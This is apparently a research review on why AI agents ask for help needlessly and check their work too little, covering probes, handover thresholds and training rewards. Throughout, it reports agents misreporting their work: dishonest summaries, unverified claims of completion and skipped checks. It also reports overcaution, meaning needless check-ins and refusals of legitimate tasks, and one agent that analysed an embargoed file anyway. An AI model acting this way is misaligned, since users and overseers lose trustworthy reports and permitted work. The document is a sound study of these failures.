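A model might have better information about its chances of success than its stated confidence reflects. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, or hidden states. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the model will succeed. If the probe works on tasks it wasn't trained on, the activations must contain information related to success.

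*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) used probes on two open-weight models and more than 22,000 coding runs. The probes predicted whether the agent's current code would pass its tests, with an AUROC of up to 0.83. They also predicted the results of edits the agent had not yet made, with better-than-chance accuracy up to about 25 steps ahead.

Some of the tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, which Kaddour and colleagues also used, but the scores aren't directly comparable. The code always fails its tests at the start of a run, so a probe can do fairly well just by detecting how far the agent has got. Kaddour and colleagues asked the harder question of whether one task's final patch was more likely to work than another's.

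Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted the outcome of whole runs. They tested three small coding models on three kinds of task and compared probes with predictions based on the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words. A probe had the highest AUROC in all nine combinations of model and task, ranging from 0.70 to 0.84, while the best of the other methods ranged from 0.58 to 0.80. They didn't compare the probes with the agents' stated confidence.

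*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compared a probe with models' stated confidence, though on factual questions, not agent tasks. The probe did better on every measure, including AUROC. On one hard set of questions, the expected calibration error of a Qwen model's stated confidence was 0.66. The probe was trained on one set of questions and remained well calibrated on a second set from a different source, so it had not just memorised which topics were difficult.

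Stated confidence can be as well calibrated as other confidence signals but worse at separating likely successes from likely failures. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence, a probe and the agreement between a model's repeated answers all had calibration errors of about 0.04, but agreement was more than twice as good as stated confidence at separating the two.

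*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that a probe was more likely to miss failures caused by a gap in the model's abilities than failures in which the model nearly succeeded. If the model lacks the knowledge to recognise a mistake, its activations may contain little sign of it. Some of the agents' false confidence therefore probably comes from not knowing that they are wrong.

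### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A probe can show that information is present without showing that it affects behaviour. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether confidence affects behaviour by changing a model's confidence directly. They first gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured the models' confidence, then repeated the questions with an option to decline. Confidence in the first round strongly predicted which questions the models declined.

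To test for cause and effect, the researchers steered one of the models, Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the average difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference as the model worked. Raising confidence made the model decline less often and lowering it made the model decline more often, so internal confidence is a cause of the model's caution in at least this setting.

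The models' stated confidence also helped predict which questions they declined, although it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that neither stated confidence nor the probabilities of the answers captures everything in the activations. The experiment used single questions, and its prompt told the model it was better to be safe. An agent that has worked for an hour may use its confidence differently when deciding whether to run another test.

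Agents don't always act on the information they have. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the model gpt-oss-20b moved through a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three cases the paper describes, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked when asked, but still moved that way.

Okcu and colleagues measured a "belief-action gap", which is the value an agent gives up when it doesn't take the action that looks best given its apparent beliefs. Reasoning before acting reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.27, even though the probes could read the model's position less accurately afterwards. The model's actions became more consistent with its beliefs without those beliefs becoming more precise. The measure is rough, because the researchers had to infer the model's preferences from its choices,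 and those inferred preferences predicted fewer than half of its actions.

An agent that doubts its script but doesn't run the tests would have this kind of gap. If such gaps are common, a developer could improve the agent's estimates and see little change in its behaviour. In the grid experiment, editing the model's activations had only a limited effect on its actions, while inserting reasoning from another decision often changed them. An agent's written reasoning may therefore influence its next action more than the information a probe can find in its activations.

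A model may also distort its confidence as it turns internal activations into words. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for the parts of two small models that raise their stated confidence in wrong answers. The models answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. Zhao and colleagues replaced the wrong answer with the right one and traced which components responded. A small group, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for most of the inflation.

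Adjusting those components reduced the expected calibration error on one set of questions from 0.49 to 0.11 in one model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the other. This doesn't necessarily mean the models became better at spotting their errors, because calibration on questions a model usually gets wrong improves even if the model just becomes less confident about everything, as GPT did when it looked for bugs.

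*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar separation in a Qwen model. One pattern in the model's activations predicted its accuracy, another predicted its stated confidence, and the two patterns were almost unrelated. If larger models and agents work the same way, we can infer little from a confident report about what the model could have worked out from its activations.

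This is a problem for the simplest version of the shared-uncertainty explanation, in which the agent over-asks and under-checks because it lacks a good estimate of its uncertainty. Training could have taught the model to sound confident whatever its activations contain, either as a separate habit or to please the user. But the model may also have no reliable way to put the information in its activations into words. In that case, the fault would still be a failure to represent uncertainty in a form the agent can use.

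### One internal signal or two?

If over-asking and under-checking come from one estimate, the activations that indicate an unclear request should also help predict wrong answers. Models do represent ambiguity internally, and according to *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025), a small number of neurons are enough to detect it.

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tested whether probes trained to recognise ambiguous questions could also predict whether the model's own answers were correct. It trained the probes on 1,000 examples from the collection Su and Cardie used. In three of twelve settings, the probes ranked right and wrong answers worse than chance. They gave better overall predictions than an ordinary probe in eight settings, but some of that improvement was probably just better calibration. Probes trained on uncertainty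 about the answer itself, which the researchers created by making the model forget things, did better in eleven.

The result suggests that doubt about a question and doubt about an answer are at least partly separate inside these models. An agent could then have too much of one and too little of the other, with a different cause for each. But the probes may have learned the typical wording of ambiguous questions instead of the model's doubt about them. If so, they would transfer badly even if the model had a single estimate for both kinds of doubt. The test also used short factual questions, so it can't show whether an agent that doubts a database request uses the same signal an hour later to decide whether to test its script.

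## Do equally confident agents differ in when they ask for help?

Models with similar confidence in their own accuracy differ widely in when they ask for help, and some ask even when no amount of doubt could justify it. A poor sense of uncertainty therefore can't fully explain how often models ask. Most of this evidence comes from single decisions by small or older models, and none of it covers checking.

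### Inferring a threshold from behaviour

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict decisions that people had already made: whether a guest kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers called a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. Most prompts included a hint about how accurate the prediction was likely to be, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. After making its prediction, the model could act on it or hand the decision to a person.

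The researchers varied the accuracy stated in the hint to measure how confident a model had to be before it acted alone. For each model, they fitted a straight line to the handover rate at different stated accuracies and took the point where the line crossed 50% as the model's threshold. They then removed the hint and measured the handover rate again. They used the stated accuracy that would have produced the same rate as an estimate of the model's confidence in its own accuracy.

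Suppose a model hands over 60% of decisions when the hint gives an accuracy of 70%, and 20% when the hint gives 90%. A straight line through these two points crosses 50% at an accuracy of 75%, which is the model's threshold. If the model hands over 30% of decisions without a hint, it behaves as if its accuracy were 85%, since that is where the line reaches 30%.

The table shows the thresholds. The last column gives the cost ratio that would make each threshold optimal under the rule 1 − c/L, where c is the cost of a handover.

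| Model | Threshold | Cost of an error, in handovers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | None |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would hand over more than half of its decisions even at a stated accuracy of 100%. The exact value has no meaning as a probability, because it comes from extending the line past 100%. A single threshold is also a rough summary for several models, because their handover rates didn't fall steadily as stated accuracy rose.

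These prompts didn't say how bad an error or a handover would be, so a high threshold isn't necessarily a fault. GPT-5-nano's 91% threshold would be sensible if an error were about eleven times as bad as a handover. But handing over a decision that is certain to be right can't be justified, however bad an error would be.

### Confidence and caution vary separately

The models' estimated beliefs about their own accuracy ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while their true average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. The estimated belief was too high in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case.

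The models' estimates of their own accuracy didn't predict their thresholds for acting without help. Llama 3.3 70B estimated its accuracy at 76% and GPT-5-mini at 80%, but Llama's threshold was above 100% and GPT-5-mini's was only slightly above 50%. Mixtral 8x7B was the most overconfident model and also one of the most cautious. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju describe GPT-5-mini as slightly underconfident yet quick to act. It underestimated its accuracy on most types of case, although its average estimate was slightly too high.

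Eight models are too few to show that confidence and thresholds are unrelated, but the large contrasts between models suggest that thresholds affect asking separately from confidence. This fits both the separate-pressures and the shared-approval explanations. The models could not check predictions and wrote no report on finished work, so the experiment can't show whether they would under-check.

### Could the thresholds be beliefs in disguise?

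The result depends on the models' confidence matching the accuracy stated in the hints, since overconfidence has the same effect as a lower threshold. GPT-5-mini might have acted at 53% because it estimated its own accuracy as higher than that. All eight models handed over less when the stated accuracy was higher, so they used the hints, but their confidence may not have matched the exact figures.

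The estimates of belief have a related weakness, because they come from the same handovers they are supposed to explain. A model might hand over more decisions when it gets no hint just because it has no statistic to rely on, and it would then look underconfident whatever it believed about its accuracy.

Kumaran and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring confidence before giving the models the option to decline. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%. In a later round, they told the models to seek advice from an all-knowing helper whenever their confidence fell below a stated level. When that level was 46%, GPT-4o still sought advice on half the questions where its confidence was 80%, according to the fitted results.

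The models also followed these instructions differently. One extra point of confidence offset a 1.8-point rise in the instructed threshold for GPT-4o, but only a 0.66-point rise for Gemma 3 27B. So models can turn confidence into a decision differently even when they have the same explicit rule.

Models with similar average confidence can also behave very differently in less artificial tasks. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested five small models on simulated clinical work, such as answering a patient's message. The models' average stated confidence ranged from 83% to 95%, but the share of cases they should have passed to a person and didn't ranged from 32% to 97%. In those cases, Qwen3-1.7B usually answered the request itself, while Llama-3.2-3B usually asked for clarification.

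But these differences may not come from thresholds, because a model could also fail to hand over an emergency if it didn't recognise it as one. The models' confidence was almost the same whether their decisions were right or wrong. One author decided which cases required a handover, and no clinicians reviewed those decisions.

### Asking when help can only lose points

The clearest evidence of over-asking comes from a test in which confidence is irrelevant. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions. A correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer earned none, whether it came from the model or from an expert. Models lost points for consulting the expert, and the prompt stated how many points they would lose and how accurate the expert was.

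At the highest penalty for waiting, 1.5 points, a model that asked the expert scored at most −0.5, even when the expert was correct. Answering alone could not score below zero, so asking was a mistake however unsure the model was. The seven models still asked between 20.8% and 94.1% of the time.

You et al. measured confidence with a separate prompt that didn't mention help, and all seven models asked for help more often when they were less confident. But the value of the help had little effect on how often they asked. When help was free, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6.

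A small charge for asking even made four of the models ask 12 to 14 percentage points more often. Five models also asked more when the prompt only added that the expert would reply after zero seconds, with no points at stake. A threshold for asking based on costs would not shift this way. The wording of the prompt seems to have triggered a habit of asking.

Poor arithmetic may explain part of this. In a separate test, the models almost always identified the larger of two numbers, but when they had to combine accuracy and cost, they chose the better action only 59% to 69% of the time. When the prompt supplied the two expected scores, their accuracy rose to between 83% and nearly 100%. The seven models also had to choose without reasoning first, which severely limits them on this kind of problem.

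Some models are instead too willing to answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers until the best policy was to decline most questions, but the models kept answering almost all of them. Insensitivity to consequences can therefore make models too cautious in one setting and not cautious enough in another.

### Changing when a model asks

Instructions can bring a model's decisions closer to the best threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that acting on a wrong prediction was four times as bad as handing over, so the best threshold was 75% expected accuracy. The table shows how often the models made the right choice, which was to hand over below that threshold and act above it.

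| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B improved only when it had both the costs and time to reason. GPT-5-mini improved with the costs alone, possibly because OpenAI doesn't let users switch off its reasoning completely. A score of about 62% without the costs isn't evidence of bad judgement, since the model lacked the information to choose the right threshold.

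The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations. For example, if the hint gives an accuracy of 91%, the error rate is 9%. If an error is four times as bad as a handover, acting has an expected loss of 0.36 handovers, less than the one handover it avoids, so the model should act. After this training, the model chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases in every test, including on films, which the training examples left out.

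Without the hint, the share of right choices fell to about 84%. The model still did the calculation correctly, but with a made-up accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. The 84% overstates how well the model chose, because it averages over several cost ratios. If an error costs 50 times as much as a handover, the threshold is 98%, and any guess in that range leads the model to hand over. At a ratio of four, where the guess matters, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

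A model can therefore learn an almost perfect rule for asking without learning how likely it is to be right. Outside an experiment, nobody tells an agent how likely its database script is to work, so a better threshold for asking would be of limited use to an agent that can't estimate that chance itself.

You et al. also fine-tuned three models, which cut the points they lost relative to the best choice on each question by 59% to 87%. But the models became less consistent when the expected score from asking stayed the same and only the mix of accuracy and charges changed.

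Letting a simple rule decide instead of the model also worked. In another test, with eight models and a real expert model, the rule compared the expected scores and chose which answer to use. It gained 0.18 to 0.27 points per question over the models' own choices. The rule worked as well with each model's average accuracy as with its confidence on each question, so most of the gain came from taking costs into account.

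### Thresholds in full agent runs

The closest test with full agent runs is *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and hold back on the other, either by asking a question or by refusing. In one pair, the task was to write a briefing from the approved 2024 version of a policy, and the agent should hold back when the official register listed the 2025 version as the approved one.

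Liu and colleagues measured how well a model distinguished tasks where it should act from those where it should hold back, and separately how readily it acted. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 distinguished them about equally well, scoring 1.78 and 1.73, where zero is chance, but GPT-5.5 acted much more readily. Their scores on both measures imply that GPT-5.5 held back on about 66% of the tasks where it should have and 9% of those where it should not have, compared with about 80% and 19% for Claude.

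Adding a strict instruction to stop and ask or refuse when anything was unclear made Claude hold back on 41% of the tasks it should have completed. Its discrimination score hardly changed, at 1.77. The same instruction helped Gemini 3 Flash, which had been too ready to act. Gemini handled both tasks correctly in 63% of pairs, up from 40%, and became better at telling the tasks apart.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found a similar separation when they asked 44 open models whether using a tool made sense in a given situation. One release of Mistral-Small-24B leaned towards acting, while another of the same size leaned against it. The researchers could make models readier to act by changing their activations or training them further, without significantly changing their ability to judge when a tool would help.

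However, a model's readiness to act may not be stable across tasks. Readiness on these questions didn't consistently predict readiness on other benchmarks. In four of the sixteen models tested with reversed wording, the apparent caution was mostly a preference for answering "no".

Neither study measured the models' stated confidence, so a model that seems readier to act might simply be more confident in general. *AgentAbstain* offers some evidence against this. On tasks where the problem appeared during the work, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had returned the relevant evidence. An agent can receive evidence without noticing what it means, but in one run GPT-5.4 wrote that a file was confidential and under embargo, then produced an analysis of it anyway.

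The strict instruction also told agents never to present unverified results as complete. Liu and colleagues scored whether the agents held back but didn't count skipped checks, so we don't know whether agents that became more cautious about acting also checked their work more.

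## What does training reward in asking and in reporting success?

One training reward can encourage needless questions and another can encourage unsupported reports of success, so the two faults don't need a common cause. In experiments on small models, changing the reward changed how often a model asked questions, and one reward that taught a model to ask useful questions also taught it to ask needless ones. Other rewards have made models more honest about their confidence. We know much less about how the leading commercial models acquired their habits, because developers describe training only in outline and change many things between releases.

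Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, so we can predict what an agent will learn by comparing the rewards for its options at a given moment. But this shows only that a reward could cause a behaviour. To show that it did, researchers can train copies of one model with different rewards, or compare a model before and after a training run. Comparing two commercial releases gives weaker evidence, because they may also differ in size, data and other respects.

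### Training a model to pause

Anthropic reinforces Claude's choice to pause when a training scenario is ambiguous. It also trains Claude on its constitution, which favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions.

Whether this training produces over-asking depends on what else the model is trained on. If every training scenario is ambiguous, like the request to split names when some customers have three-part surnames, an agent that always pauses gets as much reward as one that pauses only when it must. To teach an agent when to pause, developers also need clear requests on which pausing gets less reward than going ahead. Anthropic doesn't mention such requests in its account, though it may well use them. The training it describes could therefore have produced the needless question about the old column, but the account doesn't show that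 it did.

Anthropic suggests that Claude's tendency to check in more often on complex tasks, described earlier, gives a sense of the training's effect. But this compares Claude's behavior across tasks, not with that of a model without the training. Such a model might also ask more when a task leaves more undecided.

### Pressures not to ask

Other parts of training discourage questions. In RLHF, people often judge one reply at a time, so they can see whether an answer is useful but not whether a question would have led to a better one. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2025), Zhang, Knox and Choi suggest that this is why models tend to assume one interpretation and answer it. They propose simulating the next turns of the conversation and preferring the reply that leads to the better result.

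Many automated training tasks have no user. Suppose a coding agent receives a vague bug report. It has a 30% chance of fixing the bug if it guesses what the report means, and an 80% chance if a user answers its question. With no user to reply, asking uses up a turn and earns no reward, so the agent learns to guess. It may go on guessing when it does have a user. If the same tasks included a simulated user who replied, the agent would learn to ask.

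This could explain why Qwen 3 Coder never asked about the vague software reports described earlier, even when told that asking was critical. But that experiment didn't vary the model's training, so it can't confirm the explanation.

A model may therefore have learned to ask in some training tasks and not to ask in others. Whether it asks real users would depend on which of those tasks their requests resemble. Models from different developers could differ widely in how often they ask, even if they estimate uncertainty equally well.

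### A reward that also taught needless questions

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, trained a model to ask questions and measured the side effects. Their test, AskBench, starts with ordinary exam questions in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. A language model either removes important details from each question or inserts false claims, and lists the points that need to be resolved. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain becomes a question about "a patient" with chest pain. Another language model plays the user, revealing only what the model being tested asks about, and judges the answers.

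The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on similar problems. In each conversation, the model earned rewards as follows.

| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Asks about every point on the list | 1.0 |
| Before the last | Asks about some of the points | 0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about none of them | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Gives a final answer | −2.0 |
| Last | Answers correctly | 1.0 |
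| Last | Answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| Last | Is still asking | −2.0 |

On problems with missing details, the model's accuracy rose from 33% to 62%. It resolved every missing detail before answering 68% of the time, up from 21%. The much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 did so only 12% of the time. Yet Gemini answered 57% of the problems correctly, so the missing details were often guessable or unimportant.

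The trained model also asked more needless questions. It kept asking after resolving every point on 3% of missing-detail problems, up from 0.3%, and on 21% of problems with false claims, up from 1%. A second copy, trained on problems with false claims, did so on 46% of such problems.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the models on IN3, which contains both vague and clear requests. The original model answered every clear request without asking a question, while the first trained copy did so for 62.5% and the second for 50%. All the rates reported for clear requests are multiples of one eighth, so there may have been as few as eight such requests, and the size of the drop is uncertain.

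The rewards may explain this. The model lost 2 points for answering before the last turn, even if the answer was correct, but only 0.8 for asking a pointless question. Every training problem also had something missing or false in it, so the model could never earn a reward by answering a clear request immediately. Training on Anthropic's ambiguous scenarios could have the same effect if there were no clear ones to balance them.

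This comparison of the same model before and after training is direct evidence that training a model to ask can cause over-asking. It doesn't show which part of the reward was responsible, since the researchers didn't vary the size of the penalties. They describe the result as a conservative bias that developers can adjust to the amount of interaction they will accept.

### Paying only for questions that help

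A better reward would depend on whether the question made a difference. An agent may ask a question and then succeed, but it might have succeeded anyway. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, deal with this by running the same task with and without the question. Their method has five steps:

1. At some point in a task, choose two things the agent could ask about, such as the user's budget or arrival deadline.
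2. Run the rest of the task twice with the more promising question answered first, and once with the other.
3. Run it twice more with the agent simply carrying on, free to ask questions of its own.
4. Subtract the average score of the runs in step 3 from the average for each question. The difference is the question's value.
5. Use the results to train the agent, and to train a small controller that predicts the value of a question.

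Suppose two runs with a question both succeed, scoring 1 each, while one of two runs without it fails and scores 0. The question is worth 0.5. If all four runs succeed, the question is worth nothing, although a reward based only on success would still give the runs with the question full credit. When the agent is in use, the controller has it ask a question only if the question's predicted value is above zero.

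The value also depends on the agent. An agent gains nothing from the user's answer if it ignores it, and gains less as it gets better at working alone. Huang and colleagues therefore remeasure the values as training proceeds. When they stopped updating the controller during training, average scores fell by 1 to 7 percentage points across six tests.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with this method and tested whether it asked about vague requests in IN3 and went ahead on clear ones. The table compares the method with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that rewards the agent for its results on the task.

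| Training | Correct decisions to ask or go ahead |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| GRPO | 66% |
| GRPO with a menu of possible questions | 70% |
| CLEAT without the controller choosing which questions to try in training | 79% |
| Full CLEAT | 84% |

On this test, rewarding results alone taught the model almost nothing about when to ask, but adding the comparison with going ahead made a large difference. GRPO did help on a set of travel-planning tasks, raising the score from 27% to 42%, but CLEAT raised it to 64%.

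The 84% figure combines both kinds of mistake, so it doesn't show that needless questions became rarer. A model could improve its score just by asking about more of the vague requests. CLEAT also deducts a penalty for interrupting the user only if the benchmark specifies one. Without that penalty, a question with a tiny benefit has a value above zero, so the controller asks it even when it isn't worth the user's time.

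### Rewarding information

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward a question for what it reveals about the user's goal. They trained a small separate model, called a clarifier, which looks at the result of each tool the agent uses and decides whether to ask the user something. Its reward is

R = [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)] / L

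where G is a written statement of the user's true goal, x is the conversation so far, Q is the question and A is the answer. P is the probability the model gives to the goal, and L is the length of the goal in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. The reward is positive if the exchange makes the goal easier to predict. Irrelevant questions tend to make it harder to predict, so their reward is negative. If the clarifier stays silent, nothing changes and the reward is exactly zero.

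The average reward reached about 0.15 after 200 training steps, which means an exchange makes each token of the goal about 16% more probable on average. The simulated user gave details only in reply to specific questions. With a more forthcoming user, the clarifier could have earned the reward by asking generic questions.

Deng and colleagues also trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model with two other rewards. One was another model's rating of the question's quality. The other was the probability of the goal after the answer, without subtracting the probability before it. The table shows how each version performed when it helped the same agent with customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline.

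| Clarifier | Questions per task | Success, shop | Success, airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5% | 14.3% |
| Untrained | 4.2 | 16.5% | 13.3% |
| Rewarded for question quality | 2.9 | 18.3% | 8.0% |
| Rewarded for probability after the answer | 2.4 | 15.6% | 10.0% |
| Rewarded for information gain | 1.3 | 18.3% | 17.3% |

This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison of training, because the trained versions differed only in their reward. The reward that compared asking with staying silent led to the fewest questions and the best results overall. The effect on the number of questions is clearer than the effect on success, because there were only 50 airline tasks and an improvement of three points over having no clarifier is one or two tasks. Across five agents, the clarifier raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3% and added 0.3 steps per task.

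Information gain can still reward the wrong questions, since an answer may reveal a lot about the user without affecting what the agent should do. When Huang and colleagues used it to choose which questions their agent explored in training, the agent did slightly worse on airline and telecom tasks than with no guidance. Like CLEAT without a specified cost, the reward also doesn't account for the user's time, so asking a slightly informative question gets a higher reward than not asking.

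### How RLHF can reward confident reports

None of these rewards for asking applies to the final report, which training scores separately. In RLHF, a rater might compare two reports on the same untested script, one that reads "Everything works" and another that reads "I have not run the tests." If the rater can't run the script, only the first job looks finished. If half of such scripts are faulty and raters notice a fifth of the faults, they will find the confident report wrong only 10% of the time.

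Developers then train a reward model to predict which reply raters will prefer, and train the agent to score well on it. If raters usually prefer confident reports, the agent can raise its score by wording its reports more confidently, without doing more checking. The same process could teach a broader tendency to please the user.

Leng, Huang and colleagues confirmed one step of this argument in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024). They tested reward models directly and found that the models favoured answers with high stated confidence, regardless of how good the answers were.

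OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report also reports that the model's expected calibration error on a set of multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards. Post-training included RLHF, but the comparison doesn't separate its effect from the rest. The comparison also used the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, and a model's wording can be more or less confident than those probabilities. Neither result shows that RLHF makes agents claim to have finished work they haven't checked, though both make it more plausible.

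### Why guessing can earn more than admitting doubt

Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting doubt whenever p is above zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring encourages models to guess. Most of the popular benchmarks they reviewed, including the coding benchmark SWE-bench, gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

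They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty for errors to match. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.75, an error loses 3 points, so an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.75. The same scoring could apply to an agent that must choose between reporting success and admitting that it isn't sure.

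Claude Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It gives more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower, within the margin of error. A test that counts only correct answers would still favor Mythos 5.1. That is the incentive Kalai and colleagues describe, but the results don't show that such a score caused the change.

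### What RLVR pays for

RLVR avoids the problem of misled raters, but its reward may not depend on the agent's final message. In that case, an agent whose code passes earns 1 whether it reports "Everything works" or "I haven't tested this", and an agent whose code fails earns 0 whether it admits the failure or hides it. How the agent words its reports then depends on what it learned elsewhere, such as from raters who preferred confident reports.

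An honest report of failure can even lower the agent's expected reward if it ends the run. Suppose the agent has found a fault and has a 10% chance of passing if it keeps trying. Stopping to explain the fault earns nothing, while another attempt earns 0.1 on average. The agent therefore learns to submit something, however unlikely it is to work. This is harmless if the agent then describes the result accurately, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it does.

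Checking is different because a check that leads to a repair makes the work more likely to pass. In one study described earlier, agents' own checks removed about 30% of errors. At that rate, checking work with a 60% chance of being correct raises the chance to 72%, so RLVR rewards the check even though nobody scores it directly. For work with a 95% chance of being correct, the gain is only 1.5 percentage points, which a penalty for long runs could outweigh.

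RLVR therefore gives agents a reason to make useful checks, at least when the program tests for the errors that matter to the user. If the tests cover only customers with two names, for example, the agent gets no reward for checking customers with one name. RLVR explains false reports better than it explains missing checks.

If a language model scores the work partly on the agent's own description, a false claim could also raise the reward directly. Anthropic reviews its reinforcement learning data for lying and for reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the designers didn't intend.

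### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also reward the model for stating how sure it is. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, published in 2025, Damani, Puri and colleagues had models give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward was

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The second term, known as the Brier score, grows as the stated confidence moves away from the outcome.

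Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being correct. A model earns 0.24 on average if it states 95% confidence and 0.36 if it states 60%. In general, it earns the most by stating the true probability p, which gives an average of p². Since p² rises with p, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right, and it can't gain by deliberately choosing a wrong answer and reporting low confidence.

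In their experiments, ordinary RLVR made models' stated confidence less accurate, while this reward made it more accurate without reducing the number of correct answers. The researchers used the same models and tasks with each reward, so the comparison is good evidence that the reward caused the difference. But the experiments covered questions with a single answer, while a long agent run involves many decisions. A model trained this way could correctly state that its script has a 60% chance of working and still not run the tests.

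### Rewarding honesty about failure

OpenAI has rewarded honest reports more directly. According to the August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, sometimes by disabling its tools, and rewarded it for reporting what it couldn't do. OpenAI estimated that 2.1% of the GPT-5 reasoning version's responses in real ChatGPT use were deceptive, compared with 4.8% for the earlier model o3. The fall is consistent with the new reward working, but the two models differed in many other ways.

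Another method rewards honesty separately from the main answer. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, also from 2025, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI asked a model to follow its main answer with a second message, a confession, listing any instructions it had broken or shortcuts it had taken. They rewarded the confession only for its honesty, and nothing in it affected the reward for the main answer, so the model lost no reward by admitting a fault.

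When asked to confess, the model often admitted problems that its main answer had hidden, and its confessions became modestly more honest with training. A failure to notice a fault doesn't easily explain why the model would hide it in one message and admit it in the next, which suggests that some false reports come from what the model has learned will be rewarded in each message. But the request for a confession may also have prompted the model to look for faults it hadn't considered, as happened with coding agents when an evaluator was told to search for bugs.

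### What recent releases show

Some recent Claude models report success more accurately than older ones. In its review of the Claude Fable 5 system card, Digital Applied (2026) reports that the model wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time in one test, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to falsely claim that it had finished a task.

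Under-checking still happens. For the same June 2026 card, Anthropic studied 886 real sessions in which its own staff used Mythos 5. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a summary of the findings, lists six recurring failures, including skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. Skipping such an easy check is hard to justify at any realistic level of confidence. By the earlier rule, if an error is 1,000 times as bad as the effort of a check that always removes it, an agent should skip the check only when it is more than 99.9% sure there is no error.

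Different kinds of honesty can also move in different directions. Mythos 5.1 made fewer false claims about finishing tasks, but it was more willing than recent Claude models to say something it knew was false when instructed to, if it judged the harm to be low. It also declined fewer factual questions. If its completion claims had improved because it was better at estimating its own uncertainty, we might have expected it to decline more of the questions it would get wrong. The pattern fits better with training having affected each behaviour separately, although the model could also have become more willing to answer when unsure, which would have hidden an improvement in its estimates.

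Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, also treats needless check-ins as a current problem. Its discussion of keeping caution from "piling up" covers agents that ask for approvals they don't need or hold back routine work. The guide's remedies for the model's various faults include deleting lines from its instructions and from the notes and rules that agents carry with them. An agent may therefore over-ask partly because developers never removed warnings they wrote for an earlier model.

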